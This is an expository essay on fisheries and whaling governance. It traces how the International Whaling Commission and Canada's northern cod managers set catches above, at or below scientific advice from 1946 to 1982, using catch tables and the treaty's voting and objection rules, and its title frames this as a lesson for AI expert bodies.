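# How whaling and cod fishing bodies set catches above scientific advice, and what this suggests for AI expert bodies

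## How catch limits are set and where scientific advice enters

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is a body of governments that regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty. Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans (DFO) manages the country's sea fisheries, including the one for northern cod, which live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Each body had its own scientists, who estimated how many animals there were and how many the fleets could take without depleting them. The IWC kept its Antarctic catch limits far too high while the fleets depleted the great whales. Fleets also depleted the northern cod, and in July 1992 Canada closed the fishery, which had once been the largest cod fishery in the world. The two histories are a long record of what happens to scientific advice when an industry wants more than the advice allows, a situation that expert bodies on artificial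 intelligence may also face.

### Stocks, growth and catch

Fisheries scientists use "stock" to mean a population of one species in one area that managers assess and treat as a unit. Each year a stock gains recruits, the young animals that reach catchable size, and loses other animals to natural deaths. The difference is its natural increase, and a catch equal to that increase leaves the stock the same size the next year. Gulland and Boerema (1973), in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, define this catch as the sustainable yield. The yield is small when the stock is small, because few animals breed, and also when the stock is close to the largest size its surroundings can support. It is highest at a stock size between these two, and that highest yield is called the maximum sustainable yield.

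Suppose that a population of 100,000 whales, already below the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, would grow by 4% a year without whaling, or 4,000 whales in the first year. If whalers take 6,000, then 98,000 remain. These add only 3,920 the next year, so the same catch shrinks the population by more. If whalers keep taking 6,000 a year, about 76,000 whales remain after ten years and about 40,000 after twenty, and the 29th season opens with fewer than a hundred. Delay also makes the necessary cut larger. A catch of 4,000 would have stopped the decline at the start, but by the tenth year the sustainable yield has dropped to about 3,000, so a cut to 4,000 is no longer enough.

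A stock can shrink without being overfished. If it is larger than the size that produces the maximum sustainable yield, catches greater than its natural increase reduce it towards that size, and the fleet can keep taking any amount up to the maximum each year indefinitely.

Real whale stocks respond late, because this year's recruits are the offspring of the adults alive some years ago. Gulland and Boerema work through a case close to that of the Antarctic fin whale, in which a stock falls from 120,000 in 1960 to 70,000 in 1965, recruits equal 8% of the adults alive five years earlier, and natural causes kill 4% a year. In 1965 there are 9,600 recruits, born to the old stock of 120,000, and 2,800 deaths among the present 70,000. Whalers could take the difference, 6,800, that year without shrinking the stock. But later recruits come from fewer parents, so by 1970 the catch that holds the stock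 steady is only 2,800. If the commissioners had asked a scientist in 1965 for the right catch, either 6,800 or 2,800 could have been correct, depending on the definition. Gulland and Boerema attribute part of the confusion over the IWC scientists' changing estimates to loose terms of this kind.

With fish, the larger problem is that breeding success varies by chance. A good breeding year can enlarge a stock however much is caught, and a run of bad years can shrink it even with almost no fishing. Between 1968 and 1969, 1 million young fish joined the haddock stock on Georges Bank, off New England, while 5 million fish died of natural causes, so the stock would have shrunk even without fishing.

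### Fishing mortality, F0.1 and catch rates

For this reason, managers of fish stocks often set a target rate of fishing and let the tonnage rise and fall with the stock. The rate is called fishing mortality, or F. It applies continuously through the year, so the share of the stock removed is 1 − e<sup>−F</sup>, a little less than F. At F = 0.20, the fleet takes 18% of the harvestable fish. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich give this figure for northern cod in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, puts the share at about 16%. Natural deaths probably explain the difference. If other causes also kill cod at a rate of 0.20, some fish die before the nets reach them, and the catch is 16.5% of the fish present at the start of the year.

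Canada set its target fishing rate for northern cod at F = 0.20 because that matched a rule called F0.1. On a nearly untouched stock, one more day of fishing might add 10 tonnes to the year's catch. As fishing grows, each extra day adds less, and F0.1 is the point at which it adds one-tenth of what it did at the start, or 1 tonne in this example. Beyond that point, a fleet burns a lot of fuel for little extra fish. Halliday and Fanning, in *A History of Marine Fisheries Science in Atlantic Canada*, say that F0.1 gives almost as large a catch as the rate with the largest yield, with about two-thirds of the effort. Gulland and Boerema admit that one-tenth is an arbitrary choice. Its practical merit was that once a commission had accepted it, the scientists could calculate the catch without reopening the argument. Gulland and Boerema also point to a limit of such rules, which take the supply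 of young fish as given. Where a depleted adult stock produces fewer young, the best rate is lower still.

Scientists turn F0.1 into a total allowable catch (TAC), the most that fleets may take from a stock in a season, by multiplying the target share by their estimate of the stock's size. Any error in the estimate therefore causes a proportional error in the limit. If they estimate that there are 1,000,000 tonnes of cod, the F0.1 catch is 180,000 tonnes. If there are really 500,000 tonnes, then even when everyone follows the rule, that catch removes 36% of the fish, an F of about 0.45, which is more than twice the target.

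Scientists can't count cod directly, so they add up how many fish from each year's brood the fleets have landed and work backwards to estimate how many were once alive. This gives little information about the broods still swimming, which next year's catch depends on, so scientists need another indicator of abundance for those. DFO had two: its own autumn research survey and the commercial catch rate, which is the trawlers' catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per hour of towing. A catch rate tracks the number of fish only if an hour of towing is equally effective from year to year. But trawlers were getting better electronics and fishing the dense groups that cod form to spawn, so a crew could keep its catch rate up while the stock as a whole declined. In the mid-1980s, the two indicators implied opposite trends in the northern cod stock.

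Even with a perfect estimate, the right catch depends on the managers' aim, which may be the most fish, the most profit or a quick recovery. In Gulland and Boerema's view, managers should choose the aim and scientists should calculate the catch that serves it. For one hypothetical stock, they give catches from 50,000 to 110,000 tonnes, varying with the aim and with how strongly recruitment depends on the number of adults.

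### How the whaling commission decides

Most of the data on whales came from the whaling industry. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) required at least two inspectors on every factory ship, a floating plant that processed the carcasses. The ship's own government appointed and paid them. Governments reported the Antarctic catch each week to a statistics bureau at Sandefjord in Norway and passed on scientific information at least once a year. Only a ship's own government enforced the rules against it.

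The Scientific Committee, which the Commission created in 1950, turned this material into advice. Member governments nominate its delegates. Donovan and Hammond's *Scientific Committee Handbook* describes a body that settles scientific questions by consensus and avoids voting on them, which gives each delegation some influence over the wording. The Scientific Committee's advice on commercial catches used to go to a Technical Committee, but the Commission, where each government has one vote, made the decision.

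The Commission set a single catch limit for the whole Antarctic, measured in blue whale units. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, traces these ratios to deals that whaling companies made in the 1930s to hold up the price of whale oil. The ratios were based on how much oil each species gave, not on how many of each were left. The opening limit of 16,000 units would have allowed 16,000 blue whales or 32,000 fin whales. There was no separate limit for each species, so a crew that met one of the last blue whales had every reason to shoot it. Holt, one of three outside experts the IWC brought in during 1961, adds that the 16,000 figure came from three senior British, Norwegian and American scientists who knew neither the size nor the condition of the stocks. It was about two-thirds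 of the average catch before the Second World War.

Limits like this one are set in the Schedule, an annex to the treaty that the Commission can amend. Article V requires amendments to be based on "scientific findings" and to take into account "the interests of the consumers of whale products and the whaling industry". It does not rank one above the other, so a government could argue for a higher limit on behalf of its whalers without breaching the treaty. Article V also forbids the Commission to restrict the number of factory ships or to divide the catch among them. All the fleets therefore competed for one common total, and any cut in that total intensified the competition.

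Amending the Schedule requires the support of three-fourths of the members voting. If all fifteen governments that signed in 1946 had voted, twelve would have had to agree, so four could have blocked a change. The rule makes a limit as hard to raise as to lower, but when stocks are falling, an unchanged limit allows whalers to take a larger share of the remaining animals each year.

An amendment that wins the vote may still not bind every member. After the Commission notifies its members of an amendment, any government has 90 days to object. One objection suspends the change for everybody for at least another 90 days, during which other governments may also object, and the amendment then binds only those that have not. A whaling nation that was ready to accept a lower limit could therefore first see whether its competitors had exempted themselves, and then do the same. *Amendments To The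 Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention* (1951), a circular to members from the Commission's secretary, records an early use of the procedure, an Australian objection to a rule on sperm whales, which arrived four days before the deadline. Holt counts the combination of the high majority and the right to object among the treaty's flaws, and says that whaling states sometimes objected to decisions they had voted for. But Gambell (1993), writing as the Commission's secretary in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*, calls the procedure an "escape clause" and doubts that governments would have approved the convention without it.

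A government could also leave. If it gave notice by 1 January, its withdrawal took effect on 30 June of the same year, and other members had a month after hearing of the notice to give their own. The Netherlands and Norway left in 1959, when the whaling nations could not agree on how to divide the catch. A majority that wanted a lower limit therefore had to find one that the whaling states would not block, object to or leave over.

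### Who managed northern cod

Until 1977 most of the cod grounds were high seas, where the rules were also set by an international body, the International Commission for the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries (ICNAF), which began work in the early 1950s. Each member had one vote and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, according to Kulka, in *History and Description of the International Commission for the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries*. A standing committee of scientists from the member countries advised it. ICNAF agreed on its first catch limits in 1969 and set a TAC for northern cod in 1973, but for the first few years this limit did not restrict catches. In 1974 it was 657,000 tonnes, while the fleets caught about 372,000. Parsons and Beckett, in *The NAFO Model of International Collaborative Research, Management and Cooperation*, recall that the data were poor and could not keep up with the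 falling stocks, and that the commissioners usually took the optimistic view of how much the fleets could remove. ICNAF did not set any TACs at F0.1 until 1976.

In June of that year Canada announced that it would extend its fisheries jurisdiction to 200 nautical miles, and on 1 January 1977 it did. On average, 3% to 5% of the northern cod stock still strayed beyond that line, where foreign trawlers could reach it, but Canada now managed the whole stock. The federal fisheries minister set the catch limit without having to win a vote, and no treaty partner could opt out of it inside the zone.

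The minister's department took over more of the science at about the same time. The Fisheries Research Board, which was independent of politics, had run most Canadian fisheries research. The government dissolved the board in 1979, after which the cod scientists and the fishery managers worked for the same department. The scientific council of ICNAF's successor, the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), assessed northern cod until 1986. The Canadian Atlantic Fisheries Scientific Advisory Committee (CAFSAC), which the department had created in 1977, took over the assessments in 1987.

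Hutchings and colleagues, who are critics of the system, describe how scientific advice passed through it. Scientists at Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans (DFO) wrote working papers on the surveys, the catches and the resulting stock estimates. Other DFO scientists reviewed these papers in a subcommittee of the Canadian Atlantic Fisheries Scientific Advisory Committee. A steering committee vetted the subcommittee's report, which the public could not see, and wrote an advisory document. That document went to the Atlantic Groundfish Advisory Committee, which included the fishing industry and federal and provincial officials and made recommendations to DFO's senior managers. The minister then set the total allowable catch.

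Hutchings and colleagues concede that the science has to be condensed somewhat on its way to a minister, who cannot read every working paper. They object that the assessment documents often gave a single picture of the stock, with little sign of how far off the estimate might be or how many scientists disagreed with it, and that the documents did not evaluate the particular quotas that managers and industry had in mind.

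### Three ways to end up with too high a catch

Ignored advice is only one of three possible explanations when a stock collapses under a body that had scientists.

An override is a decision to allow a larger catch than the body's own scientists advised. For example, the scientists might advise 100,000 tonnes and the minister might allow 150,000.

Mistaken advice is advice that was too high, usually because the scientists overestimated the stock. For example, they might advise a catch of 150,000 tonnes when 75,000 would have met the target, and the minister then sets the limit at 150,000.

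Softened advice is advice that someone weakened before it reached the decision-maker. For example, the scientists' analysis supports a catch limit of 100,000 tonnes, but a committee above them recommends 150,000, and the minister accepts that figure in good faith.

The fleet gets 150,000 tonnes in each case, so an observer cannot tell from the quota alone what went wrong. An override is the easiest failure to document, because it only requires comparing the advice with the decision. Scientists discover mistaken advice years later, when they have more data and recalculate how many fish there were. Softening may leave no evidence except drafts, memoranda and the memories of the people in the room. The failures can also occur together, as when a minister exceeds advice that was already too high. When scientists offer a list of catch options, a minister who picks the largest has not overridden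 them, however bad the choice turns out to be, so it matters a good deal who drew up the list.

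## Whaling limits and scientific advice in the meeting records, 1946 to 1982

### The 16,000-unit limit

The IWC's first Antarctic limit, 16,000 blue whale units (BWU), came from mistaken scientific advice. The IWC inherited it from a wartime conference in 1944, where Norway proposed 16,000, the United States 15,000 and Britain 20,000. According to Holt, the delegates cared more about agreeing on some total than about its size. The three senior scientists behind the 16,000 argued that it would cut the catch to half that of 1937/38, that a short season would keep the catch sustainable, and that the stocks had probably grown while the war kept most of the fleets away. Later research didn't confirm that growth. The Norwegian delegate afterwards conceded that the number was "just a bit too much", and the Norwegian scientist admitted that if the guess was too high, "whaling will soon be a thing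 of the past".

Counting several species toward one limit made a bad limit worse. Whalers hunting a single species tend to stop before the last animals are gone, because a voyage that finds only a handful of whales doesn't cover its fuel costs. Under a common limit, fin whales paid for the voyage, so whalers could keep taking blue whales even when few were left. The effect is clear in the catches by species, which come from the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LVI* (1965), a Norwegian compilation of the reports that the fleets sent to Sandefjord. The totals include a few humpbacks.

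| Season | Blue whales | Fin whales | Sei whales | Total in BWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946/47 | 8,865 | 12,877 | 2 | 15,304 |
| 1955/56 | 1,611 | 25,289 | 276 | 14,874 |
| 1961/62 | 1,118 | 26,438 | 4,749 | 15,253 |
| 1964/65 | 20 | 7,308 | 19,874 | 6,986 |

From 1946/47 to 1961/62 the total hardly changed, while the catch of blue whales dropped by 87%. The fleets made up the difference with fin whales, and when those ran short, the fleets went further north for sei whales. *The New Whaling Agreements*, a 1965 note in the conservation journal *Oryx*, puts the sei whales killed in 1964/65 at about a third of the whole Antarctic stock. The figure of 20 blue whales in 1964/65 partly reflects a ban on hunting them in most of the Antarctic.

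The total catch also did not show how much harder the whalers were working. In 1955/56 the catcher boats, which chased the whales and brought them to the factory ships, spent 14,893 boat-days catching 14,874 units, or about one unit per boat-day. In 1961/62 they needed 29,952 boat-days to catch 15,253 units, or about half a unit per boat-day, even though the average boat's engine was 40% more powerful. Some of the fall may be due to the longer seasons that the IWC allowed from 1959/60, which probably included poorer weeks. Even so, anyone could have worked out the trend from the published statistics, without a model of whale populations.

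### Advice, limits and catches side by side

The limits and the catches up to 1964/65 come from the Committee for Whaling Statistics. The later catches and most of the advice come from Holt, who went through the IWC's reports meeting by meeting. The catch figures are the ones governments reported, and the Soviet reports were partly false.

Holt is an interested witness, because he sat on the Committee of Three, whose advice the IWC overrode in 1963, and later campaigned against whaling. But where official records cover the same events, they mostly agree with him, and his errors look like slips. He gives the catch for 1964/65 as 8,429 units, which would mean that the fleets broke a voluntary limit of 8,000. But 8,429 is the previous season's figure. The official figure for 1964/65 is 6,986, and the national shares Holt himself reports add up to nearly the same. He puts the 1958 meeting in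 London, while the International Whaling Commission's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1959) puts it in The Hague. He also says that a 1964 proposal failed with 10 votes in favour and 3 against, which would have been enough to pass it, so he has probably swapped the numbers. His account of why commissioners voted as they did is harder to check, because part of it rests on what he saw and heard in the room.

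| Season | Scientists' advice (BWU) | Limit (BWU) | Catch (BWU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946/47 to 1952/53 | 16,000, the guess of 1944 | 16,000 | 14,867 to 16,416 |
| 1953/54 | 15,500 | 15,500 | 15,456 |
| 1954/55 | No new figure | 15,500 | 15,324 |
| 1955/56 | 14,500, as a step towards 11,000–12,000 | 15,000 | 14,874 |
| 1956/57 | Large cut in fin whales, no total | 14,500 | 14,745 |
| 1957/58 | Below 15,000, no figure | 14,500 | 14,851 |
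| 1958/59 | Catch too high, no figure | 15,000 after objections to 14,500 | 15,301 |
| 1959/60 | Catch too high, no figure | 15,000 | 15,512 |
| 1960/61 | Blue and fin whales still declining, no total | None | 16,434 |
| 1961/62 | Committee of Three at work | None | 15,253 |
| 1962/63 | Committee of Three at work | 15,000 | 11,306 |
| 1963/64 | 2,500 for fin whales, none for blue and humpback, sei unknown | 10,000 | 8,429 |
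| 1964/65 | As for 1963/64 | None (8,000 by voluntary agreement) | 6,986 |
| 1965/66 | 2,500 | 4,500 | 4,089 |
| 1966/67 | Below 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,511 |
| 1967/68 | 3,100–3,600 | 3,200 | 2,804 |
| 1968/69 | About 3,160–3,440 | 3,200 | 2,469 |
| 1969/70 | Most scientists: 2,480 at most; Japanese: 3,280–3,630 | 2,700 | 2,471 |
| 1970/71 | Most scientists: 2,180; Japanese: 2,590–3,005 | 2,700 | 2,470 |
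| 1971/72 | Most scientists: 1,930; Japanese: 2,780–3,130 | 2,300 | About 2,250 |

From 1967/68 the advice is an estimate of sustainable yield, and from 1968/69 it is the sum of separate estimates for fin and sei whales.

The IWC's large overrides of scientific advice on the size of the catch date from 1963/64 to 1966/67, though a common account has it ignoring its scientists for decades. Until 1954/55 the limit matched what advice there was. The 1955/56 limit was the first above the advice, by 500 units. For the next four seasons the scientists said that the catch was too high but not what it should be, and for the three seasons after that the IWC was waiting for a new committee's findings. In 1963/64 the limit was roughly three times the advice, even after adding 900 units to the advice for sei whales, about the latest catch of that species. In 1967/68 and 1968/69 the limit fell within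 the scientists' range. From 1969/70 to 1971/72 it was above what most of them advised but no higher than the Japanese scientists' estimates allowed.

The IWC resisted or put off its scientists' advice on the total catch for about a dozen seasons, from 1955/56 to 1966/67, and sided partly with a minority in three more. "Decades" is closer to the truth for the delay in setting separate limits for each species, which the scientists asked for in 1955 and got in 1972.

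Holt quotes the whaling historians J. N. Tønnessen and A. O. Johnsen, who say that the IWC lowered the limit only after the fleets had failed to fill it. This fits the cuts of 1953, 1963 and 1965 well but those of 1955 and 1956 poorly, because the catch was then within about 1% of the limit and the gap arose mostly because the right closing date was hard to predict.

### Warnings without numbers, 1953 to 1959

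The cut to 15,500 units in 1953 passed without dissent. It followed a report by a sub-committee with one member from each of the five countries that sent factory ships to the Antarctic: Norway, Britain, Japan, the Soviet Union and the Netherlands. The fleets had just fallen more than 1,100 units short of the old limit.

A year later the IWC's scientists concluded that fin whales were declining as well as blue whales. They thought a catch of 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable. But they expected the commissioners to reject such a large cut all at once, so they recommended reducing the limit in stages, beginning with 14,500 units in 1955/56. Holt says they were "playing politics". Most of the scientists also wanted a separate, very low limit for blue whales, but two of the three Norwegian members thought this unworkable, and it never reached the Commission as a recommendation.

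The scientists' softened advice led to more excess catch than the commissioners' decision to override it. The scientists had proposed a limit of 14,500 units a season, although they thought that at most 12,000 was sustainable. At the 1955 meeting, the commissioners allowed 15,000 for the coming season and postponed the 14,500 limit until the season after. From 1955/56 to 1961/62, the fleets took about 107,000 units. At 12,000 a season they would have taken 84,000, so the excess was 23,000 units, equivalent to 46,000 fin whales. If the fleets had kept to 14,500 every season, they would still have taken 101,500 units, so the scientists' proposed limit would have allowed about three-quarters of the excess. They meant 14,500 as a first step, but Holt records no lower total from them until 1963.

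In 1954 the commissioners had said that if fin whales also showed clear signs of depletion, the IWC should make a "very substantial reduction" at once. Two years later, the Norwegian scientist Per Ottestad presented the first serious population analysis of the fin whale. It depended on a guess that the stock had numbered 300,000 to 350,000 before whaling, but it convinced every scientist on the committee except the Dutch one, E. J. Slijper, that the stock was falling sharply. The committee asked for a substantial and urgent cut in the fin whale catch, and the commissioners reduced the limit by 500 units, or 3%.

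The scientists had given the commissioners little help in setting a lower limit. A few months earlier, a sub-committee had drawn up figures for each species in case the IWC wanted them: 1,500 blue whales, 1,250 humpbacks and 26,000 fin whales. Together these equal exactly 15,000 blue whale units, which was the limit at the time. In 1957 scientists from France, Japan, Norway and Britain called the catch "dangerously high" but again proposed no alternative. The commissioners kept the limit at 14,500 units.

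Slijper argued that the evidence was too thin for any recommendation, and the Dutch delegation, whose country had a single factory ship to keep in business, opposed one cut after another. Critics have since accused Slijper of dishonesty, but Holt, who had no sympathy for the Dutch position, finds only slight circumstantial evidence for this and notes that Slijper brought more scientific material to the 1954 meeting than anyone else. Slijper was right that the evidence was weak. Two of the three methods scientists used to tell a whale's age later proved untrustworthy, and the third, counting the layers in a plug of wax from the ear, had made the whales look half their real age. Correcting that error, however, strengthened the case that fin whales were declining fast.

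Under a 1956 decision, the catch limit was not to exceed 15,000 units in any season, but the IWC could vote each year to lower it for that season. In 1958 the Dutch delegation proposed 16,000 units, and the IWC voted to keep the limit at 14,500. All five Antarctic whaling countries then lodged objections, which exempted them from the lower figure. The 15,000 limit applied to them again, so their fleets had a higher limit than before the vote.

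The scientists repeated their warning in March 1959, and no government proposed a new figure at that summer's meeting. Norway and the Netherlands were leaving the IWC in the dispute over national shares, so the catch limit of 15,000 no longer bound them, and they set limits for their own fleets.

### The Committee of Three

By 1960 the IWC was close to collapse, and its remaining members could not agree on how depleted the whale stocks were. The IWC adopted two proposals from the British delegation. It suspended the Antarctic limit for two seasons to help members reach a deal on shares of the catch, and it brought in outside experts.

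While the suspension lasted, each country was supposed to hold its catch to the level it had adopted for 1959/60. The Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics L* gives the text of this resolution and some of the limits governments then set for themselves. For 1961/62 Norway chose 5,100 units and Japan 6,680. Adding the Soviet Union's 3,000, Britain's 1,800 and the 1,200 the Netherlands had pledged brings the total to almost 17,800, well above any limit the IWC had set. The 1960/61 catch of 16,434 units was the largest since the war.

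The resolution on outside experts called for three specialists in population dynamics, the study of how births, deaths and catches change the size of a population. The specialists had to come from countries that didn't hunt whales from factory ships in the Antarctic, and had to report within a year on the sustainable yield of the stocks and how to increase it. The IWC also declared that it would bring the limit into line with the findings by 31 July 1964. Canada moved the resolution and nobody voted against it. The Japanese delegation supported it only in principle. It objected that the report would not have to pass through the IWC's Scientific Committee, and it was unwilling to promise in advance to act on the experts' advice.

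The experts were D. G. Chapman of the United States, K. R. Allen of New Zealand and Holt, a British scientist on the staff of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Holt says the United States worked hard for the plan behind the scenes because it had helped set up fisheries commissions around the world and feared that a collapse of the IWC would damage them too.

The IWC's scientists said their advice had so far depended on "rather qualitative indexes". The three experts wanted to estimate stock sizes and yields. They planned the work with the IWC's scientists in Rome in the spring of 1961, and the team then transferred all the catch statistics and biological data, more than a million items, to punch cards for a computer. Specialists in population dynamics can estimate the size of a stock from how quickly the catch rate falls as whalers remove a known number of animals. If removing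 25,000 whales lowers the catch per boat-day by a tenth, and few young whales replace them, there were about 250,000 at the start. The specialists work out the death rate from the ages of the dead whales, then calculate the sustainable yield from the stock size, the death rate and the number of young whales joining the stock.

The whaling countries were supposed to provide £8,000 for the work but did not authorise the money in time. As a result, the experts did not hold their second joint meeting with the IWC's scientists until December 1962, and the study finished at least a year late. The IWC reinstated the limit of 15,000 units for 1962/63, and the fleets caught 11,306.

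The final report went to the commissioners before their meeting in July 1963. The review *Some developments in Antarctic whaling, 1962–64* (1964) counts the committee's reports among the most important items on the agenda. The experts and the IWC's scientists concluded that blue whales and humpbacks were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. Fin whales could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units, but the fleets had just killed 18,668. If whalers went on taking more than 5,000 a year, the stock would be close to extinction in 10 to 20 years, depending on the size of the catches. If they stopped after one more season, the stock would take about 11 years to grow large enough to yield 20,000 whales a year. On those figures, whalers would give up 55,000 whales over the 11 years and recover that loss in less than four years by catching 20,000 a year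 instead of 5,000. The scientists could not give estimates for sei or sperm whales.

### The votes of 1963, 1964 and 1965

In 1963 the commissioners considered three proposed limits of 4,000, 10,000 and 12,000 units. Even the lowest was higher than the fin whale yield, since it also had to cover sei whales. Japan and the Soviet Union proposed 10,000, and the IWC adopted it.

According to Holt, many commissioners who wanted a limit of 4,000 voted for 10,000. They expected at least three whaling countries to object to the lower figure on economic grounds, which would have returned the limit to 15,000, as had happened in 1958. Holt thinks they were almost certainly right. The 1958 objections make this plausible, as does the fact that the 1963 amendments came into force that October.

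The compromise limit of 10,000 units probably saved some whales, even though the fleets took only 8,429 units. The Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LIV* (1965) breaks down the catch by country. Japan and the Soviet Union each stopped almost exactly at their agreed shares, which would have been 50% larger under a limit of 15,000. Norway and the Netherlands couldn't find enough whales to fill their shares. The fleets still killed 13,870 fin whales, nearly three times the sustainable yield.

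The scientists had also asked the IWC to drop the blue whale unit. The commissioners refused, saying it was the only practical system they could administer. They protected humpbacks throughout the southern hemisphere, and blue whales in the Antarctic except in one sector south of Africa and the western Indian Ocean. Japan wanted that sector left open because the pygmy blue whale, a smaller race, lives there. A year later the IWC voted to close that sector too, and Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Britain and the Soviet Union objected. Blue whales got full protection in 1965, and the five countries then withdrew their objections.

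In 1963, some delegates argued that there was no point in paying for more research if the IWC wasn't going to use it. The commissioners voted to continue the research by six to three, with four abstentions. By a show of hands, they reaffirmed their pledge to follow the scientific advice by the following July.

The last meeting before that deadline took place in Sandefjord, Norway, in June 1964. Japanese scientists now had much higher estimates of the fin whale yield, but even these were below the existing limit. The United States and Australia proposed cutting the limit from 4,000 units to 2,000 over three seasons, which the American delegation said the 1960 pledge required. Norway and Iceland proposed 6,000 units, Japan and the Soviet Union proposed 8,500, and Norway and the Netherlands finally proposed 8,000. None of these proposals won a three-fourths majority, and this time there was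 no earlier limit to fall back on, so the IWC missed its own deadline and was left without an Antarctic limit.

Opponents of the American proposal cited Article V, which mentions the whaling industry's interests, and said their industries could not bear such cuts. The non-whaling countries had joined a compromise in 1963, but this time they would not vote for a limit far above what the evidence supported. The four remaining Antarctic whaling countries announced their own voluntary limit of 8,000 units and caught 6,986.

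The IWC asked the FAO to take over the stock assessments. The FAO replied that it would not help if the IWC used the results "merely for the organization of the more efficient destruction of the resource". In 1965 Johan Ruud of Norway resigned as chairman of the Scientific Committee because the IWC kept ignoring the committee's advice.

At a special meeting in May 1965, the United States proposed a limit of 3,000 units for the coming season, Norway and the Soviet Union proposed 4,000, and Japan proposed 4,500. The members unanimously adopted Japan's figure, together with a recommendation that governments support further cuts. The Soviet delegation defended its own figure as a transitional one, based on incomplete science, that would give the industry time to adjust. *The New Whaling Agreements* gives two reasons for Japan's insistence on a high limit. Japan had spent heavily on its fleet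 and wanted to earn the money back. It also could not be sure that the Soviet Union would respect a lower limit, because the Soviet Union had not agreed to a scheme for placing foreign observers on factory ships.

The article in *Oryx* treats the 1965 limit of 4,500 as a plain override of advice to take no more than 2,500. The article is independent of Holt because its publisher had observers at the meetings, but the publisher is a conservation society and so not neutral. In Holt's account, the override was meant to be temporary, and the scientists were more flexible. They were unhappy with 4,500 but saw it as the first major cut, and they asked the IWC to turn the promise of later reductions into a binding commitment. They wanted the limit lowered to about 2,500 immediately only if the IWC refused. At the regular meeting that followed, the commissioners committed themselves to bring the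 total catch for 1967/68 below the combined sustainable yields of fin and sei whales, and no government objected.

The British government was more optimistic. A minister told Parliament that the result was "welcome evidence of the determination of the Commission" and that the limit would come down far enough for the stocks to start rebuilding (Hansard, 1965).

### From 3,500 units to limits by species

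The IWC came close to keeping its 1965 promise. In 1966 its scientists estimated the sustainable yield at 4,500 fin whales and 4,500 to 7,500 sei whales, or 3,000 to 3,500 units. They wanted a limit far enough below 3,000 for fin whales to start recovering, and asked the commissioners to consider a complete ban on hunting fin whales. The commissioners unanimously chose 3,500, the top of the yield range. In 1967 the estimated yield was 3,100 to 3,600 units. The commissioners voted down a Japanese and Soviet proposal for 3,300 and set the limit at 3,200. The fleets could find only 2,804 units that season.

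Matching the catch limit to the yield was a real change, but it differed from what the minister had told Parliament. It would only have kept the fin whale population at a small fraction of the size that could yield 20,000 whales a year.

By then the main disagreement was among the scientists. In 1967 the Japanese members argued that where a sei whale stock was still larger than the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, the catch limit should equal that yield, even though the stock would then shrink. The committee gave the commissioners no recommendation on this point.

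The gap widened in 1969. Most of the committee thought fin whales could sustain a catch of at most 1,650 units, while the Japanese scientists put the figure at 2,450 to 2,800. All agreed on about 830 units for sei whales. The commissioners set a limit of 2,700, which was 9% above the majority's total of about 2,480 and well below the Japanese total. They kept the limit at 2,700 in 1970, although the majority had lowered its total to 2,180. For 1971/72 they set 2,300, against a majority total of 1,930. The Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics LXX* (1972) lists the national shares of that limit as 1,346 units for Japan, 904 for the Soviet Union and 50 for Norway.

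Whether these limits overrode scientific advice depends on whose advice counts. When a committee that works by consensus is divided, the commissioners have no rule for choosing between the majority and the minority. In 1971 the Soviet scientists suggested advising something between the two. The higher estimates came from Japan, which had the largest fleet. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the Japanese scientists were insincere.

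The International Whaling Commission dropped the blue whale unit in 1972. That year it also rejected a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, which the UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm had just asked it to consider. Its own scientists opposed a halt too. They said that, like the blue whale unit, it would treat separate stocks as one, and they feared losing the data that whaling provided. The Commission's *Schedule Amendments Made at the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1972) replaces the limit of 2,300 units with limits of 1,950 fin whales, 5,000 sei and Bryde's whales combined (the two closely resemble each other), and 5,000 minke whales, a small species that had not previously counted towards any limit. The sei and minke limits equalled the scientists' estimates of sustainable yield, and the fin whale limit was below their estimate.

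### The New Management Procedure

Under separate limits, the commissioners could still bargain over each number. The New Management Procedure, which the IWC agreed in principle in 1974 and adopted in 1975, removed some of that freedom. Scientists now assessed each stock separately and compared its size with its size before whaling. If a stock had fallen below about half its original size, its limit was zero. The IWC later extended the zero limit to stocks that nobody had yet hunted and that scientists knew too little about. Holt regards the procedure as the IWC's response to pressure for a complete halt to whaling.

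The rule closed one fishery after another. From the 1978/79 season, commercial whalers could not legally take sei or Bryde's whales anywhere in the southern hemisphere. In 1979 the IWC banned factory-ship whaling for every species except minke whales, and in 1981 it set all sperm whale limits at zero. Governments could still object, as they had in the 1950s, but did so less often. No government objected to the 1977 amendments to the IWC's list of limits and protected stocks, according to the IWC secretary's circular, *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Amendments to the Schedule* (1977).

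Minke whales were the exception before the procedure came in. For 1973/74 the IWC kept the limit at 5,000. Japan and the Soviet Union objected, set their own limits of 4,000 each and killed about 7,700 between them, more than 50% over the IWC's limit. They had some grounds for doubting the figure, since the scientists had said in 1972 that their estimate of the minke stock was too low but had not agreed on a better one.

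After 1975 the limits for minke whales mostly followed the scientific advice, at between 6,000 and 8,000 a year for the southern hemisphere, and the disputes shifted to the estimates themselves. *A Ray of Hope For the Minkes* (1980), from ECO, a newsletter that environmental groups handed out at IWC meetings, describes one such dispute. The Scientific Committee had agreed on limits for three of the six Antarctic areas. Japan asked to keep the previous year's limits in those three areas, 1,076 whales more than the scientists recommended, arguing that the estimates from sightings at sea were arbitrarily low. The IWC's Technical Committee rejected the request by 15 votes to 6 and backed the scientists by 17 to 3. The scientists had not agreed on limits for the other three areas, where a lower limit that several of them favoured won by 14 to 5, one vote short of what it would need in the full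 Commission. The newsletter also reports that the scientists had found a significant error in their earlier calculations, which meant that the previous year's limits had been much too high.

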